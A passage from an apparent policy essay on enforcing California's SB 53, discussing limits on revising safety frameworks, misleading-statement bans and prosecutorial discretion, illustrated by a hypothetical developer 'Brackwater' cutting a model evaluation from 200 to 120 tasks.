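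Limits on revision would help in a narrower way. At present a developer can publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. California could require notice before a developer weakens a commitment, and keep the old version in force for any model the developer has already begun testing. Brackwater could then not cut the test from 200 tasks to 120 in the week of a launch. It could still write a vaguer framework for its next model. It might also have to keep running a test that researchers had since found useless, unless a regulator could waive the rule.

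The ban on misleading statements applies even to companies with vague frameworks. If Brackwater promised only "appropriate evaluations" but told customers that it tested every model thoroughly for biological risks, the Attorney General could sue over that claim. Bonta's case against OpenAI already relies partly on what the company told the public. However, a careful developer might respond by saying less, or rely on SB 53's good-faith defence. The ban would be more useful if developers had to state in each model report which tests they had run and which they had not finished.

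Prosecutors can also choose which developers to pursue most strictly. When a developer promptly reports its first breach of a precise promise, the Attorney General could publish the facts and seek a small penalty or none, as ASIC did in the Netwealth case. When a developer has hidden what it did, he could seek the maximum penalty and count as many violations as the law allows. Brackwater would then have less reason to remove the promise from its framework, and more reason to report the 80 missing tasks itself.
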